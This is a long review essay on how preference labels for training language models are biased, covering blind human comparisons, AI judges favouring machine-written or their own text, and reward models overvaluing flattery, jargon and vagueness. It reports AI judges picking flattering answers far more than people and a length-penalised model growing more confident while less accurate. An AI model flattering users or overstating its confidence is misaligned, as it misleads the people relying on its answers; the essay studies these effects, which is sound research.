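Preference labels are usually more useful when the judges don't know who wrote each text. The model is trained only on the two texts and which one won, so if the human text won because of its byline, the model may learn to favor some irrelevant feature of the wording. Exceptions include condolence letters and memoirs, where readers reasonably care whether anyone had the experience described. A blind test excludes that consideration, so a developer who relies on one is treating it as unimportant.

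Hiding who wrote a text may not prevent bias, because readers can often guess. In the fiction experiment, the AI detector Pangram identified 97% of the excerpts from prompted models as machine-written, but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. The trained writers liked prompted excerpts less the more machine-like the detector rated them. The density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. The rest could be due to other weaknesses in the prose, or to the writers recognising machine-written text and marking it down. General readers did not like the more machine-like excerpts any less.

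### Professional work

*GDPval*, a 2025 benchmark, makes the same kind of comparison on tasks from people's jobs. Experts from the relevant industry compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, tied with or beat the human on 47.6% of tasks, so the graders preferred the human's work a little more than half the time. OpenAI's models had been improving roughly linearly, and the models of late 2026 would very likely score higher.

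Blinding was imperfect here too, because the researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Some newer scores on these tasks come from AI judges instead of people. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) keeps the blind comparison with the expert's work but uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge. In a check, three AI judges agreed with one another on 72% to 77% of comparisons. A win rate from this setup measures what an AI judge prefers, so it isn't evidence that experts now prefer the models' work.

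### What a quick reading misses

One of the GDPval tasks asks for a profit-and-loss statement for a music tour. Suppose that a model returns a well-formatted document with clear headings and a summary, but understates the profit by $40,000 because it subtracts the same tax twice. The accountant's version is a plain spreadsheet with the right total. A reader with two minutes may well choose the model's version, although the tour manager who has to pay the band would choose the accountant's once the mistake came to light. If the reader's choice becomes a training label, DPO makes the faulty statement more likely relative to the correct one. The example is invented, but formatting was one of Claude Opus 4.1's strengths in GDPval.

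Using blind panels of experts helps, up to a point. An accountant knows to check the taxes, where errors are common, and has less reason to trust or distrust a document from the start if there is no name on it. In the fiction experiment, the trained writers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, and they objected to clichés that general readers let pass.

But an expert has to take the time to check. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, annotators working from English to Ukrainian spent an average of 0.3 seconds per source word. That is 200 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, but they also had to read the translation and mark its errors in that time. Those working from English to Chinese took five times as long. Kocmi and colleagues found that speed did not predict how well annotators agreed, but people who read quickly can agree because they all missed the same mistake.

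A 450-word excerpt can show a writer's command of voice, but even an expert panel cannot judge from it whether a plot holds together over 300 pages or whether a reader will want to return to the book. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models of the time could not sustain a long narrative on their own.

### From an average preference to a label

Even a strong average preference for machine text does not justify rejecting every human reference. General readers chose the fine-tuned excerpt for its quality 70% of the time, so always labelling the human text as rejected would have contradicted 30% of their choices. To follow readers' preferences, a developer needs their judgment on each pair, as Stiennon and colleagues collected, or an automatic score that reliably predicts it.

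In translation, the automatic scores are not very reliable. Kanojia and colleagues checked three reference-free metrics against the human scores from 2025. When two translations of the same passage differed, the metrics gave the higher score to the one people had scored higher only 56% to 58% of the time. Two of the three were smaller versions of the metrics that Xu and colleagues used to build the CPO pairs. Among the translations that people rated best, those two metrics' scores were almost unrelated to the human scores, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.17. Choosing between a professional's translation and a strong model's usually means comparing translations of this quality.

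A model trained on automatic scores can rank much higher on them than in human evaluation. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a translation model in the 2025 competition, was trained on scores from a metric and an AI judge. It came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of 16 language pairs, but in the human evaluation it was the highest-scoring machine for only one.

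## Whether AI judges favour machine-written text more than people do

Sceptics about ranking model text above human text argue that an AI judge's labels reflect both the quality of a text and the judge's preference for a certain style. This argument doesn't depend on the human references being good. If people prefer the same style, the labels are still a fair guide to what readers want. To find out, researchers need people and models to judge the same texts, because a judge that usually picks the machine's text may be right.

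### An early warning

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) described an early AI judge. GPT-4 receives a task and criteria, writes out evaluation steps, and scores a text, typically from 1 to 5. The researchers averaged 20 sampled scores per text. On news summaries, the scores had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, higher than any earlier metric they compared.

GPT-4 was also tested for bias on news articles that both freelance writers and GPT-3.5 had summarized. Even when annotators preferred the human summaries, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score. The gap was less than a quarter of a point, but even a small difference can decide a close comparison. A good correlation with human ratings does not rule out this bias, because a judge that adds 0.1 to the score of every machine-written text can still rank those texts correctly against one another.

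Liu and colleagues offered two explanations. The annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (an agreement score of 0.07), so the human summary may not have been better in many of the pairs. Alternatively, GPT-4 may apply the same idea of a good summary when it judges as when it writes. The researchers called the result preliminary, but warned that models could reinforce their own habits if developers used such scores as a reward.

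### Products, papers and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test with 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item already had a human-written text, which was the shop's description, the paper's abstract or a Wikipedia plot summary. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote another. For products, they worked from a list of facts GPT-4 had extracted from the human description. For papers, they had the full text minus the abstract, along with a target length because their abstracts otherwise came out two to three times too long. For films, they had only the title and year, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

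The same five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. They were not asked which text was better written. Each pair of texts, one by a human and one by a model, was shown in both orders. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same kind of choice for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written each text. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine-written text.

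| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Text by GPT-4** | | |
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |
| **Text by GPT-3.5** | | |
| Products | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 57% | 56% |

Laurito and colleagues define bias as the gap between the two columns, since a preference that people share could reflect real quality. In five of the six rows, the models favoured machine text more than the people did. If the people's choices count as correct, the gap is also the minimum share of comparisons that a model would label wrongly. That minimum is 53 in 100 for GPT-4's product descriptions and 12 in 100 for its film summaries.

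The size of the gap is uncertain because few people took part, and Laurito and colleagues call their human baseline preliminary. All five models predate 2025, and the experiment used only one prompt per item type to ask for a choice.

Many of the models' choices also depended on the order of the texts. Llama chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Showing each pair in both orders stops this from favouring human or machine text, but the order preference still pulls the results towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. Its measured preference for machine text would be only 58%. Position effects therefore probably make the models' preference look weaker than it is.

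### Style, quality or identity

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Yu (2025) questioned the comparison with discrimination. Nobody told the models who had written each text, so they may have responded to surface style rather than authorship. Some of the human texts may also have been less polished, which would make part of the preference legitimate. Yu asked for tests with expert-written texts and a more diverse group of human judges.

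The original team responded in *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025). They point out that shops often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. They argue that if the machine texts were better by human standards, the human assistants should have favoured them as often as the models did. They accept that style may be the cause, and describe a "halo effect" in which a familiar style makes the product itself seem better. They also agree that larger human studies are needed.

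The reply deals well with the quality objection in principle, but in practice it relies on the choices of six people per type of item. The dispute over identity matters less for preference training, because the model learns from the winners' wording whether or not the judge could tell who wrote them.

The product result shows that models respond strongly to machine style. Any effect of style is a mistake there, because a shopper should judge the product and not the prose describing it. In preference training, the same response could be partly justified, because the developer wants to improve the text itself and a judge comparing two answers is supposed to consider how they are written.

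### One shared taste or five separate ones

Because the same five models wrote and chose, the data can also show whether each model prefers its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the team's public counts, covering 21,828 valid choices. They form three tables, one for each type of item, with five writers down the side and five choosers across the top. Żatuchin split each cell into parts:

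$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the share of trials in which chooser $j$ picked writer $i$'s text over the human one, and $\mu$ is the overall level. The writer effect $a_i$ is high if every chooser tends to pick that writer's text. The chooser effect $b_j$ is high if that model tends to pick machine text, whichever model wrote it. The bracket equals 1 when writer and chooser are the same model and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is a model's extra preference for its own text, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. In a complete table, $\gamma$ is the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other twenty.

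| | Chooser's own text | Other models' text | Own-model premium | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Papers | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | 0.14 |

Żatuchin calculated the p-values by reassigning which chooser counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways. For the three tables together, 17 of the 120 assignments gave a premium at least as large as the real one, so p = 0.14. The writer's own model chose its text more often than any other chooser did in only four of the 15 rows, compared with three expected by chance.

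By contrast, each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

There may still be a premium, even though the results show no clear one. The 95% interval for the combined figure runs from −0.008 to 0.046. The test had about a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05, but only an 80% chance at 0.034 and less for smaller premiums. The film results were the least informative, partly because they were unstable. In repeated runs, GPT-3.5's preference for GPT-4's film summaries went from 54% to 66% to 70% as the number of invalid answers rose. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the same company, so the data provide little evidence on whether judges favour related models.

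Żatuchin declares a business interest, as he runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. Such a company has a stake in whether one text can appeal to every model. The counts are public, so others can repeat the calculation.

### Why another company's judge may not help

Developers often try to avoid bias by using a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the answers. This helps against a model's preference for its own text, but does little against a preference for machine text that the models share. In the product data, switching to another model's judgment would have lowered the average preference for machine text from 78.8% to 77.5%. For GPT-4's descriptions, the models' preference exceeded people's by 41 to 59 percentage points.

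A panel of AI judges is also biased if its members share a preference for machine-written text, and their agreement can make the result look more reliable than it is. In the Dolly data, GPT-4 usually preferred ChatGPT's answers to the employees'. A judge from another company might well have reached similar verdicts, so the preference may not be due to OpenAI having made both models. Only human judgments of the same pairs could show whether GPT-4's verdicts were wrong.

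### Newer writers, same direction

The models in those experiments are old, but the gap persists with newer ones. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 stories people had posted on Reddit with 100 by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3. People and one open-weight AI judge scored the stories on 11 qualities without being told who wrote them. People's scores for the two groups did not differ significantly on nine qualities, and were higher for the machine stories on authenticity and elaboration. The AI judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all 11.

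| | Human stories | Machine stories |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity, rated by people | 3.16 | 3.27 |
| Creativity, rated by the AI judge | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Surprise, rated by people | 3.20 | 3.07 |
| Surprise, rated by the AI judge | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value, rated by people | 2.90 | 3.08 |
| Value, rated by the AI judge | 4.65 | 5.00 |

On creativity, the judge's gap of 0.10 points is no larger than the human raters' gap, but the judge gave every machine story a perfect score. If a developer had turned these scores into preference pairs, a human story could at best have tied with a machine story. Tutone and colleagues describe this as self-preference, but the perfect scores went to stories by all five models, which better fits a preference shared across models.

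The study used only one AI judge. The human and machine stories answered different prompts, so the raters did not compare two versions of the same story. Reddit users, not professional authors, wrote the human stories. None of this explains why the AI judge's scores differed between human and machine stories on so many qualities where people's scores did not.

### Summaries unlike the machine's

If AI judges favour machine style, a human text should do worse the less it resembles machine text. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, looked for this pattern in summaries of news stories and how-to articles. To reduce the effect of length, they kept only articles with a human summary of 95 to 105 words and asked models for summaries of about 100 words. Nine judges, most with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, made over 94,000 comparisons. A judge's choice counted only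 if it stayed the same when the order of the two summaries was swapped.

The researchers measured how many words and short phrases each machine summary shared with the human one. All but the smallest judge chose the machine summary more often when the overlap was low, even when a model with only 1 billion parameters had written it. The judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. As the two summaries became more alike, the judges mostly gave inconsistent answers that depended on the order of the summaries.

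A preference for machine style would produce this result, but so would a difference in quality. When two summaries share most of their wording, neither can be much better, and a judge has little reason to prefer either. When they share little, one may well be worse, and some of the human summaries came from the CNN and Daily Mail collection, which had already fared badly with Stiennon and colleagues' labelers. Fang and colleagues collected no human judgments, so their data cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, a developer who used these judges to label pairs would most often reject the human references that differ most from what models already write.

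*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), by contrast, found that all five AI judges rated human summaries higher than machine-written ones for informativeness and faithfulness to the source. The judges scored human summaries and one another's on five datasets, and the researchers excluded each model's scores for its own work. Crowd workers also preferred the human summaries overall. The gap in the judges' scores was smaller for coherence and conciseness, and several models matched or slightly beat the human summaries on those qualities.

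AI judges can therefore recognize when human text is better, at least when they are given a rubric focused on content. Fang and colleagues asked only for the "best summary", without specifying how much polish should count. The two studies also used different judges and human summaries, so the rubric may not be the main reason their results differ.

### What judges overvalue

Researchers can find out which features of a text attract a judge by changing one at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, a model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so that both texts in each pair were rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models and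 three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) judged the same pairs.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 39% of pairs. Disagreement was greatest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%. An answer that says exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being" could beat one that explains how exercise lowers the risk of diabetes. The AI judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about half the time for people. A preference for lists was much less of a problem because, although models chose the list in 89.5% of pairs, people usually liked it too.

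Some of these habits probably come from human choices. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model can exaggerate a slight human preference. In the controlled pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so on average the models favoured features that people mildly disliked.

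A model wrote all of these answers, so the experiment did not compare human text with machine text. But it suggests how a human-written reference could be ranked lower without being worse. An employee's answer of two plain, specific sentences has none of the five features, while a chatbot's answer may have several.

Other comparisons also find that AI judges differ from people, but not always in the same direction. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, 17 to 40 percentage points more often than two people did. That test had only 30 pairs, and one of the two people was the paper's first author. *DSArena* (2026) covers reports by AI data-analysis agents and uses much newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They agreed with people's votes on only 66% to 67% of comparisons. People gave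 more weight than the judges to charts and visual clarity, and less to statistical justification. An AI judge can thus differ from people by giving more weight to substance, and in such cases the human votes may not be the better guide.

### Correcting one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose correcting the reward model with extra training pairs. For example, they take an existing pair in which neither answer has much jargon and have GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected one. The reward model then trains on the chosen answer against the altered rejected one, so that it learns not to reward jargon.

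After this training, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original reward models had favoured lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so the training overcorrected. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed, so this test would not have revealed the problem.

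A correction can work on its target and still cause trouble elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

$R_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Four models were trained at each of three values of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 8, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the models' average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed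 where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as pressure moving from one feature to another. Reward models also give confident answers higher scores, and expressing doubt takes extra words. Penalising length therefore adds to the pressure to leave out expressions of doubt. The explanation fits the rise in confidence, but that rise was small, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew mostly because accuracy fell. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out a fact. Flattery did not change significantly. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model.

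They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot certify a correction, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The result of training depends on what the starting model tends to write, which a fixed test set may not reflect. The proof constructs four starting models that share one reward model, one correction and one test set, so every score on that test set is identical. After training, one model has improved without picking up another bias, one has improved but picked up another bias, one has picked up a bias without improving, and one has simply become worse.

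A developer can tell these cases apart only by training with the corrected reward, or at least using it to select among a model's answers, and then examining the new outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness, with at least two different starting models. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to show that it had removed a bias without creating another. Even the full procedure covers only the features a developer thinks to measure.

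Correcting an AI judge for specific features, such as length or the use of lists, may miss other differences between machine text and human references. A more direct check is to have people judge a sample of the same pairs and compare how often they and the corrected judge choose the human reference. If the judge still rejects it much more often than people do, the correction has not removed the judge's bias towards machine text.

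## Whether an AI judge favours its own text

The models that chose between products, papers and films preferred machine-written text, but Żatuchin found no clear evidence that any of them favoured its own text more than the other models favoured it. Other researchers have reported such self-preference, sometimes large. It can distort a preference label only when the judge, or a closely related model, wrote only one of the two answers. In self-rewarding loops the judge wrote both, so self-preference gives neither an advantage. The risk is most direct when a developer has a model compare its own answer with a human reference.

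### Deserved and undeserved wins

A strong model often writes the better answer, and a fair judge should then choose it. How often a judge picks itself therefore reveals little about bias. Take two hypothetical judges that each compare their own answers with another writer's on 100 prompts:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer better, judge chose it | 65 | 45 |
| Own answer better, judge rejected it | 5 | 5 |
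| Own answer worse, judge chose it | 5 | 25 |
| Own answer worse, judge rejected it | 25 | 25 |
| **Raw win rate for own answer** | **70%** | **70%** |

Judge A's win rate is justified because its answer was better 70 times. Judge B's answer was better only 50 times, but it also chose half of its worse answers.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate these cases with a formula. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, $u$ the share of its worse answers that it chooses, and $m$ the share of its better answers that it rejects. Then

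$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,m$$

For Judge B this is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. For Judge A it is zero, but only because five undeserved wins cancel five undeserved losses. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on $u$, the rate of undeserved wins.

Even a judge with a high $u$ may not favour its own text. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and may then pick a wrong one regardless of who wrote it. Self-preference should be defined as how much more likely a judge is to choose its own worse answer than an equally poor answer from another model. If Judge B also chooses half of the other models' worse answers, it judges poorly but shows no self-preference.

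### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that judges favour their own text because they recognize it. They used fine-tuning to change how well a model could pick out its own news summaries. The better a model recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them. This makes recognition a plausible cause, although fine-tuning could also change a model's preferences directly. Żatuchin cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models, which poses a problem for the theory.

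Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, explained the effect by familiarity. On their account, a judge gives higher scores to text it finds predictable, whoever wrote it, and its own text is usually very predictable to it. The measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text $y$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\log \pi(y \mid x)\Big)$$

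where $\pi$ is the judge's own probability for the text. A perplexity of 5 means that the judge was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it had five equally likely options. In the earlier hypothetical pair of 40-token answers, the model's output had a log-probability of −40 and the human reference −90. Their perplexities are $e^{1} = 2.7$ and $e^{2.25} = 9.5$.

The two accounts lead to different expectations for human text:

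| Pair | If recognition is the cause | If familiarity is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's own text and a human reference | The human text loses too often | The human text loses too often |
| Another model's text and a human reference | No bias | The human text loses too often if the judge finds it less predictable |
| Judge's own text and another model's | The judge's text wins too often | The more predictable text wins too often |

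The middle row matters most for choosing a judge. If judges favoured only text they recognised as their own, a developer could protect human references by using a judge that had written neither answer. That would not be enough if judges favour familiar text, because models tend to find one another's text predictable too. The preference shared by the models in Laurito and colleagues' data fits familiarity better. Familiarity would also put some human writing at a greater disadvantage than other kinds. A standard contract clause has low perplexity and would lose little, but an original metaphor could make a human answer lose the comparison.

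### How much survives a control

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested AI judges on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where researchers can check which answer is right. Stronger models chose their own answers more often. Much of this preference, though not all, was justified because their answers were more often correct.

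Roytburg and colleagues then added the missing comparison. For each question on which a judge had given a worse answer than its opponent, they found other models that had also done worse than that opponent. They had the judge compare each of these models' answers with the opponent's, and subtracted the probability that it chose the other model's answer from the probability that it chose its own. They reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons.

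On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. About half of the individual results (51%) remained statistically significant. A few examples show the spread:

| Judge and task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
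| Qwen2.5 72B, multiple-choice knowledge | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, translation | 42.4% | +3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The average therefore does not show that some judges strongly favour their own text. Larger models still tended to show a stronger preference, as did the Qwen models on several tasks.

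The last row comes from a rerun of the summarization experiment behind the recognition theory. The effect reversed for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which chose other models' worse summaries more often than their own. That result needs care because GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. If GPT-5 favours summaries by older GPT models, the GPT-4 summaries it still marked down would be unusually weak, and GPT-4 would have good reason to reject them. The results for mathematics, code and multiple choice do not have this problem. On those tasks, two, seven and seven of the 11 judges, respectively, kept a significant excess.

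The control compares how a judge treats its own text with how it treats other models' text, so it cannot show whether the judge is fair to people. A judge that gave every machine answer the same undeserved advantage over human references would pass.

### Answers of equal quality

Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 20 models' answers to 100 prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. On pairs deliberately chosen to be close, this rule matched three human experts' grouping 79.8% of the time.

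Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, and the researchers recorded how often it chose that answer in both orders. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the same judge firmly chose a designated answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias.

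Seven of the 20 models failed to reach 80% accuracy on pairs where one answer was clearly better, and four of those seven were close to guessing. Only three of the 13 that passed were close to neutral. Of the other ten, six favoured themselves and four disfavoured themselves, each by more than 0.08.

The baseline reflects how decisively LongCat chooses between other models' answers, but not how much judges in general like LongCat's own answers. If every judge likes them more than the two scoring models did, LongCat's figure would be high even if it did not favour its own text. Claude's answers may likewise be written in a way that other judges also reject. Żatuchin's method accounts for each writer's general appeal, so it would separate that appeal from self-preference.

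Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) made that kind of adjustment for captions of photographs in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*. Twelve models that accept images each captioned 4,500 pictures and scored all 54,000 captions. The researchers put every judge's scores on a common scale, then compared each judge's scores for each writer with those of the average judge. All 12 models scored their own captions higher than the average judge did, by between 0.5 and 3.0 standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, described some wood as beehives, invented a beekeeper, and gave its caption a perfect score, while most other judges rated the caption below their own averages.

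This is the clearest evidence here of a general self-preference, but it conflicts with Yang and colleagues' mixed result. The studies differ in their tasks, models and adjustment for a writer's general appeal. Koyama and colleagues' figures are in standard deviations, so they show the direction of the bias but not how many preference labels it would flip.

Showing the judge human captions as a guide did not reliably reduce its bias, which fell from 1.08 to 0.55 for GPT-4o but rose from 1.84 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

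### The effect of a label

In all these experiments, a judge could infer authorship only from the text. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the text from the knowledge of who wrote it. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a common list of 200 sentences, rather than writing stories. Because the models shared the same list, prose style could not reveal which model had made a selection. A simple classifier still identified the right model from its choices 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

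The same ten models scored the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven gave their own selections a higher average score than the others. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also put Kimi's selections near the top. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, models still scored their own selections 0.18 points higher. This advantage came from two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores, and it fell to 0.003 points when they were excluded.

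The researchers then labelled selections for the judge as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model", sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average than those with the other label, and the true source made no significant difference. The label shifted scores in the same direction for all ten judges. Six of them both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's.

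A second test used research proposals that one model had rewritten into a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered scores for feasibility by 0.12. A label can therefore change the criteria a judge applies as well as how high it scores.

Chae and colleagues see these results as evidence against familiarity as an explanation, because each judge did not favour its own habitual choices, which should have been familiar to it. The argument is sound for the label effect, since identical content cannot be more or less familiar. It is weaker for ordinary prose, because perplexity depends heavily on wording, which this experiment deliberately held constant.

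Judging prompts for preference pairs usually do not name the authors, so the label effect should seldom affect the training data. It could when a developer asks a model to review "your previous answer" alongside a human one. Labels can also help human text. In *The Silent Judge*, a 2025 study cited by Chae and colleagues, judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's or a human's to answers labelled as a language model's.

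### Judging a relative's work

Developers often use a strong model both to write training answers for a smaller one and to judge the result. The smaller model learns the strong model's style, so the judge may favour the smaller model's text almost as it would its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage*. SPIN's MT-Bench results are at risk of this bias, because SPIN's chosen answers came from ChatGPT and the usual MT-Bench judge is GPT-4, from the same company.

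Koyama and colleagues found a similar pattern among the image models. LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high scores to the captions of two successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reused some of LLaVA-1.5's components and training data, and LLaVA-OneVision learned partly from descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model wrote. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other. Neither company has published its full training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two models learned from the same text.

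In an older experiment, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave four models a question with two background passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Żatuchin applied the own-model test to their results and found an advantage of 15 percentage points for a model's own passage. The estimated advantage for passages by a model of the same family was about as large. The reason may be content rather than style, because a passage that a model wrote repeats claims the model already treats as true and so can seem more credible to it.

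### What a reward model inherits

A reward model doesn't write text, but it can favour text like that of the language model it was built from. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models with different origins ranked the answers that eight language models gave to 977 prompts. This comparison did not require knowing which answers were best. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked text from their own base model or its family slightly higher than other reward models did.

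Training on preference data that included Tulu's answers also made reward models score Tulu's text higher. The bias towards the base model remained when the researchers compared only reward models with the same training data.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced a related inherited bias to the pretrained models on which reward models are built. They had ten reward models score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma had given its top scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. Across 54 such questions, Llama-based reward models tended to favour words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones words about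 relationships.

The language models underneath had the same leanings in their probabilities, even before any training as assistants. To compare them, the researchers used the relation behind DPO, in which the log-ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward. If $p$ is Gemma's probability for a word and $q$ is Llama's, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. Of about 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" ranked second to last, above only a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes.

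Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. On 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. With more than about 100,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap mostly disappeared, but with that much data there was still a gap between these two and a Qwen-based reward model.

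These tests used single words about values, so they do not measure how a reward model scores a human reference. They do show that a base model's probabilities can carry over into a reward model's scores, which human preferences were supposed to shape. A preference for familiar text could enter a reward model this way. If the base model assigns a human phrasing a low probability, the reward model may start by giving it a low score, and only enough contrary examples will change that.

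### Remedies and their costs

Removing authorship labels takes no extra computation and, on Chae and colleagues' evidence, avoids a shift of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but it leaves the clues in the text. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote both answers in one style before judging, which reduced self-preference by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin's summary. The rewriting takes extra computation and can alter the content. It also means the judge assesses the substance of a human reference but not the person's own prose. If the developer then trains on the original texts, the label applies to a style that nobody has judged.

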